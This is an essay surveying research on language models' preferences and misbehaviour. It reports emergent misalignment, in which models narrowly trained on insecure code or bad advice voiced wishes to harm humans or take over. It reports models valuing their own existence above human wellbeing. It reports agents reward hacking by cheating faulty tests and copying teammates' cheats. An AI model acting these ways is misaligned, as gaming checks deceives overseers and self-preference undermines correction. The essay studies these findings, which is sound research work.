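Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with an unfinished sentence about not revealing its secret goal, and the model completed it with "making paperclips". They find it extremely implausible that training had rewarded this goal, and think the model took it from stories about dangerous AI. If so, a goal that Bostrom chose for being unlike a human's appeared in a machine because humans had written about it. However, the prompt strongly suggested a sinister secret, and the model didn't act on the goal.

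Other behaviour looks much less human. Some models have ranked 9.11 as larger than 9.9, and Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled "3 + 5 = 8" incorrect and then, a line later, correct. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network was trying to play a sensible character and failing, like an actor with contradictory stage directions. That may be right, but it is difficult to refute a theory that attributes humanlike behaviour to the character and any other behaviour to a failure to play it.

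Another experiment bears on whose preferences these are. In a user's message, a coin flip decides whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 will work out the odds of rolling a seven with two dice (heads) or write a program to poison a city's water (tails). The message stops just before the result. When the model continued the user's message, it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Over 50 versions, some with the sides swapped, it consistently favoured the result that led to the task it preferred. Before the conversational training, the same model had usually given each side a probability of about 50%.

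The model was writing the user's words here, so a preference had spread beyond the Assistant's own lines. Perhaps the network itself has preferences and is only playing the Assistant. People who hold this view picture the network as a "shoggoth", an alien monster wearing a friendly mask. If they are right, understanding the Assistant would help predict the network about as much as understanding Hamlet helps predict the actor. Or perhaps the Assistant's traits leak into everything the network writes. Marks and colleagues don't think the result settles which explanation is right.

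### Narrow training, broad changes

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported a result they called emergent misalignment. After they trained a language model to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests, its responses began to express a desire to harm humans or take over the world, although the training had nothing to do with either.

Marks and colleagues explain this by asking what sort of character would slip a security flaw into someone's program. The reasoning resembles inverse planning, with characters in place of goals:

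$$P(\text{character}\mid\text{code})\propto P(\text{code}\mid\text{character})\times P(\text{character})$$

Here is how one flawed program might change the probabilities, with invented numbers:

| Character | Probability before | Chance of adding the flaw unasked | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 97% | 0.1% | 6% |
| Careless | 2% | 30% | 38% |
| Malicious | 1% | 90% | 56% |

If the user had asked for insecure code, perhaps to teach a class about security, all three characters would have been about equally likely to write it, so the probabilities would have stayed at 97%, 2% and 1%. When researchers trained a model on the same code but changed the prompts to request the flaws, it didn't become broadly misaligned. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which doesn't teach the child to bully.

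Someone using folk psychology would probably have predicted the effect of changing the prompts, since any teacher knows that the reason for an action matters. It is less clear whether they would have predicted the original result. It seems natural in hindsight, but they could equally have predicted that the model would act like a careless programmer who was otherwise nice. Marks and colleagues themselves call the result surprising. In a related experiment, training a model to use archaic names for birds led it to state that the United States has 38 states, as if it were the nineteenth century. Few people would have predicted that either, though they could explain it afterwards.

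Marks and colleagues report that Wang and others found a feature in GPT-4o's internal activity that strongly controlled emergent misalignment and was also active when the model read quotations from morally questionable characters. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the misalignment was broad but uneven across questions. A model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training partly predicted how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. Both findings suggest that the training brings out something already in the model, but people couldn't have used folk psychology to predict which questions would be affected most.

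A language model's behavior can change substantially after its initial training. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports training Llama-3.3-70B, a model with 70 billion adjustable numbers, on risky financial advice. The share of misaligned answers rose from 0 to 40.7%, and the model's score on a test of honesty fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. The researchers then shifted the model's internal activity in a direction associated with honesty in the original model. Depending on the method, this reduced misaligned answers to 24.2% or 20.8% and raised the honesty score to 79.4% or 74.6%, well above the original 56.3%.

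If a model's aims could change this much while its abilities stayed the same, that would be direct evidence for orthogonality. But these scores don't measure ability, and a model could become both more hostile and worse at mathematics. Brief training on bad financial advice presumably leaves most of a model's knowledge intact, but to find out how much, researchers would need to compare its results on mathematics, programming and long-term planning before and after the training.

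This evidence has two further limits. Most of it concerns what models say, and a model that announces a plan to take over the world may do nothing about it. The aims in question also belong to villains, who are as familiar from human writing as helpful assistants. Even if the abilities turned out to be identical, this would show that quite different human aims can go with the same abilities, as Armstrong's list of saints and serial killers does. It would be much weaker evidence about a goal like counting sand.

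### Training beyond human examples

Chess and Go programs have reached superhuman strength without learning from human games, so a machine can learn to pursue an aim without imitating a person. Marks and colleagues still expect the Assistant, the character a language model is trained to play, to account for most of the model's behaviour, because adapting a character the network can already simulate is easier than learning a new way of pursuing goals. They compare this to evolution turning the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers. But they admit that much heavier training could weaken the argument. It didn't seem to them to weaken in 2025, when such training increased a lot, though they offer no measurement.

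*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that models trained on human text will move away from human-like thinking on the way to superintelligence. In the discussion, its author imagines a model that reasons about as well as a person with an IQ of 160. By chance, some of its attempts at a problem are closer to the level of an IQ of 200, and others to 120. The model has learned from many people at the 120 level but from nobody at the 200 level. Rewarding its best attempts therefore strengthens whatever new mechanisms produced them and weakens the parts that imitate people. By the time the model is superintelligent, little of its thinking may resemble a human character's.

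Another participant replies that rewarding good answers also strengthens human traits, such as diligence and concentration. More importantly, the new machinery might make the model better at mathematics without giving it any new goal, since developers would still reward it for doing what users ask. The same participant also worries that, because people associate relentless reasoning with paperclip maximizers, a model that learns to reason relentlessly might pick up the rest of the character.

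Someone else points out that fiction includes kind superintelligences, such as the ones that run Iain M. Banks's Culture. The author answers that humans wrote their lines, so the text doesn't contain anything a real superintelligence would say. This is a good point about ability, because nobody can learn superhuman physics from a novel, but it is less convincing about values. A writer doesn't need to be superintelligent to describe a character who cares about people, though that doesn't guarantee a model would keep caring as its thinking became less human.

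Human intuitions may be fairly useful for the language models people talk to now, and may become less useful as training moves further from human examples. The intuition that some goals don't fit a highly intelligent mind is about superintelligence, where the evidence from current language models is weakest.

### Whether preferences become more consistent

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether language models have consistent preferences. They described 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them. They presented each pair in both orders, in case a model favoured whichever option came first.

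They then looked for a set of utilities that would explain the choices. In their model, each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², which allows for some inconsistency. The probability of choosing x over y is

$$\Phi(d),\qquad\text{where}\quad d=\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}$$

Φ is the standard function for turning a point on a bell curve into a probability. If x's average utility is 1 higher than the other option's and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

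These utilities described larger models' choices better than smaller models' choices. Larger models also had fewer circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. If a model chose at random, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would be circular, but in the largest models fewer than 1% were.

This fits Taylor's suggestion that consistent values go with high intelligence, but it doesn't show which values those are. Some of the values Mazeika and colleagues found were disturbing, and in some cases models valued their own existence above human wellbeing. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as a person might have expected consistent preferences and some self-regard, while someone who thinks of it as sophisticated autocomplete would probably have expected neither.

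Most of this evidence consists of answers to hypothetical questions. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models in four areas, such as religion and policy. On average, the fitted rankings correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices that the researchers had held back, but the researchers also found a gap between these rankings and what the models did. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) similarly found that preferences inferred from a model's choices under uncertainty described its actions substantially better than its stated preferences did. Human intuition could have predicted this gap, because people also say they want things and then act differently.

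Consistency may also depend on the kind of question. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models for numbers, such as how much a particular person would pay for a flight or a hotel. No single utility function could reproduce the answers. The models were estimating someone else's preferences, so the result doesn't contradict Mazeika and colleagues, but it is a reason not to assume that a model with a consistent ranking is consistent in everything it does.

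### Whether errors become less consistent

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether capable AI systems will fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They gave models the same task at least 30 times and split the errors into two parts:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance},\qquad\text{incoherence}=\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

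Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers differ from each other. Suppose the right answer is 100. A model that always answers 110 has a squared bias of 100 and no variance, so its incoherence is 0. A model that answers 99 half the time and 103 the other half has an average of 101. Its squared bias is 1 and its variance is 4, so its incoherence is 0.8. The second model is much more incoherent by this measure, even though its answers are much closer to 100.

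Hägele and colleagues tested several models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. When models reasoned for longer or took more actions, variance made up a larger share of their error. This also held when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. But instructing models to reason for longer slightly reduced that share in most cases, so length itself may not be the cause. A model that gets stuck might think for longer and then guess. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* also argues that these experiments don't settle whether the paper's conclusion is correct.

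The results for model size were mixed. Larger models in the Qwen3 family were less incoherent on easy questions and tended to be more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* points out that incoherence fell with size in four of five groups of questions for another family, Gemma3. The critic mainly objects to the word "incoherence", because a model that almost never makes mistakes could score as highly incoherent if its few mistakes all differed, while a rock would count as perfectly coherent. In a reply, one of the researchers agreed that the term had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise description.

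Hägele and colleagues also argue that systems which reliably pursue one fixed aim are "measure zero" among all dynamical systems, so a random pick would have no chance of finding one. The critic quotes Claude Opus 4.5's reply that the same is true of systems that can write grammatical English. Yudkowsky's critics accuse him of a similar counting argument, which uses the number of possible minds to predict strange goals. Hägele and colleagues use the number of possible systems to predict that machines won't steadily pursue any goal. Both arguments need to account for what training does.

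Most of these experiments provide little evidence about goals, because a chess player who makes a different mistake in every game may still want to win every time. In one exception, Hägele and colleagues repeatedly asked Claude Sonnet 4 a question about being disconnected, and the model's choice between two answers changed almost every time. They picked this example because the answers varied so much, but it suggests that a model can lack a settled preference about something many people would expect a mind to care about.

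The paper also includes a small survey that Jascha Sohl-Dickstein first published in 2023. Four people listed 60 AI models, organisms, famous humans and institutions. Five others ranked them by intelligence, and another six ranked them by how well their behaviour fitted a single consistent goal. Entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less consistent. This is weak evidence about intelligence itself, but it supports the conjecture that people associate a single fixed aim with simple creatures.

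### Cheating among AI agents

Psychologists have found that people are more willing to break a rule after seeing someone else break it with approval. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to test whether language models do the same. Each agent was one session in which a model worked on a task with tools.

Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test, which no correct solution could pass. The instructions prohibited cheating, such as writing code that recognized the test and returned the expected answer, and required the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't do the task. Only 7% of agents working alone cheated. Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' work. Among those who saw a cheat that the system had accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest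 work.

So far, the agents behaved as the theory about people predicts. One sentence explaining that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests led 30 of 68 lone agents to cheat. A warning from an honest teammate helped much less once the system had accepted a cheat. After the warning, 82% of agents copied an accepted cheat, compared with 20% who copied an unlabelled one.

Other results fit human intuition less well. In one experiment, copying fell only from 96% to 68% when the record stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the agent responsible. In another, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat still cheated. A message from the cheater recommending the method made no difference. Most people would probably have expected the penalty to reduce copying more and the recommendation to have a small effect.

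A second explanation, from Vaid, is that the cheat showed agents how to pass. Honest code always failed the test, so a teammate's cheat was the only working example they had. This would explain why agents copied cheats that the system had rejected. Both explanations can be true, and the difference between accepted and rejected cheats suggests that approval matters too.

Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents in which one agent always cheated and each agent saw the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But none of the 3,055 agents cheated when they moved on to a second problem. In a separate experiment, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated again later in the same conversation, compared with 32% of a control group. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were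 39% and 32%.

The experiments concern behaviour more than goals. Vaid didn't retrain the models, so a model had the same abilities in the setting where it rarely cheated as in the one where it almost always did. That looks a little like orthogonality, but the model could have had the same final goal in both settings. An agent that always wanted the system to accept its work might be honest until it learned of a way to cheat, and then cheat.

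Models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, while GPT-5.6 Terra cheated in 58% of cases after seeing one. Differences in training may explain the gap better than differences in ability. Vaid warns that the ranking could change with the setting, because other researchers found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

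Vaid's study had no human participants, so it tested a theory about people rather than people's own predictions. To test folk psychology directly, researchers could describe each set-up to volunteers and ask them to guess how many language-model agents would cheat and how many human programmers would. If the guesses about humans matched the models' behavior better than the guesses about the models did, that would suggest people know enough to predict these systems but are misled by thinking of them as machines.
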